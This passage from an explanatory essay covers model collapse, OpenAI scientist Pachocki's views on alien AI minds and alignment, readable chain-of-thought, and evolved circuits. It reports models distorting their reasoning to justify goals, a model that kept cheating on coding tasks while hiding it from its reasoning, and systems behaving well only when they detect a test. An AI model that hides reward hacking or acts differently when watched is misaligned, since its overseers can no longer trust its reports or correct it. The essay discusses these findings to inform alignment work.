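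Models that train on other models' output can also lose variety. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs in one human text in 1,000, and a model learns from 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 37%, and then the model never learns it and can't pass it on. If each later model learns from 1,000 texts by the one before, the chance that the phrase has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. Common phrases are much less likely to disappear, so the texts become more alike.

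In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the extreme form of this process "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and each later model on the output of the one before. After several generations, a passage that began with medieval church towers ended in a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models don't collapse if developers add the models' output to the human text instead of replacing the human text.

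Collapse is therefore unlikely to produce a capable alien mind. A model that writes nonsense about jackrabbits is strange but also worse than its predecessor, so a developer would notice and discard it. Milder losses are more likely to persist, because successive models could lose unusual opinions, minor languages and rare ways of arguing while their scores in mathematics and coding kept rising. These models would still be human-like, but they would resemble a narrower range of people.

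### Pachocki's alien intellect

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is also worried in part by changes that don't reduce performance. In "An Alien Mind," he describes AI as "grown more than designed" because it results from repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. The resulting system uses abstract concepts and can simulate some aspects of human behaviour. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how it works as a whole.

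He thinks this intelligence can't be directly compared to human intelligence. A system can be very useful or very dangerous once it matches enough human abilities, even if it lacks others, and its capability becomes harder to judge as it surpasses people in more of them. Current methods also tend to produce faster improvement in abilities that are easy to measure, so a system can become superhuman in some respects while remaining poor in others.

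Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that a system tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment means that it holds broad principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. Value alignment is harder because more capable systems work with more abstract ideas and in settings less like the ones they were trained in.

He finds a weakness in each of the two main methods of teaching values. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but may fail in situations the training didn't cover. The other method builds on good examples in human writing, so that a model starts out with decent habits of thought. But if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. He believes this probably happened in recent computer-security incidents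 involving another company's model.

OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' reasoning and has tried not to reward or punish what the models write there, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything. Developers now find reasoning text less reliable because it increasingly blends with messages that developers do have to supervise, and because models are getting better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down.

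Pachocki has seen more of these systems than almost anyone, but his essay doesn't measure how alien they are. A different origin doesn't by itself make the result different, since AlphaZero arrived at many human chess concepts without being taught by humans. People also bend their principles to reach goals. His argument is stronger as a warning about values than as a description of how machines think. He adds that progress is possible and reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

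### Keeping systems readable and familiar

Developers can train for readability. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave its next model, R1, readable examples to start from and rewarded it for keeping to one language. The company reported that this reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier for people to read. DeepSeek accepted that loss, but a larger one might be harder to accept, particularly if competitors avoided it.

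However, a readable explanation may not be honest. In an experiment published in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on a coding task. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Rewarding a model for reasoning in a single language is much safer than punishing particular thoughts, because it targets the form of the reasoning, not its content. But both methods influence text that OpenAI has tried to leave alone. Pachocki hopes to make reasoning more readable without making it less honest, partly by learning more about how different training objectives interact. He also suggests training monitors that can examine a model's internal activity as well as its words.

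People can also select against strangeness more generally, by rejecting successors they find hard to understand. Even weak selection could make a large difference. Suppose each generation moves a system one step in a random direction along some scale of strangeness. After 100 generations, it will typically be about 10 steps from where it started. If developers undo a tenth of the accumulated distance each generation, it will typically stay within about 2.3 steps. If training instead pushes every generation one step in the same direction, the system ends up 100 steps away without correction and about 10 steps away with it.

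Correcting strangeness in AI systems depends on measuring it, and people can correct only the kinds they notice. They would notice a mixture of languages at once, but not a preference hidden in lists of numbers. They would also have to stay involved long enough to make the corrections, which is why Pachocki wants people to remain part of the improvement process. If AI systems took over the selection as well, their standard for what counts as strange might drift along with the systems they were judging.

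### Odd designs and ordinary goals

A system with a strange design can still have familiar goals. AlphaZero's plans surprise grandmasters, but its goal, like theirs, is to win at chess. Thompson's circuit does exactly what he rewarded. It even responded sensibly to tones that were not used during its evolution, with a steady 5 volts for all those above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for all those below 1.6 kilohertz. People who care only about what a system does may have no reason to object to a strange design.

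Engineers can observe what an evolved circuit does only under the conditions they test. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. When he warmed the chip to 43 degrees, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones, and when he cooled it to 23.5 degrees, it flickered for the other. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Thompson had to run these tests to find out when his circuit would fail, whereas engineers can usually predict this for conventional digital circuits, which they design to tolerate such small differences.

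The problem was fairly easy to fix. Another circuit from the final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there. Thompson planned to evolve future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. AI developers can similarly shape a system's goals by training it in many different situations and rewarding it only if it behaves well in all of them.

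The situations that matter most are harder to test. Pachocki wants future systems to hold human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them. A researcher can find out how a chip responds to heat by heating it, but a system capable enough to recognise a test may behave well only because it is being tested.
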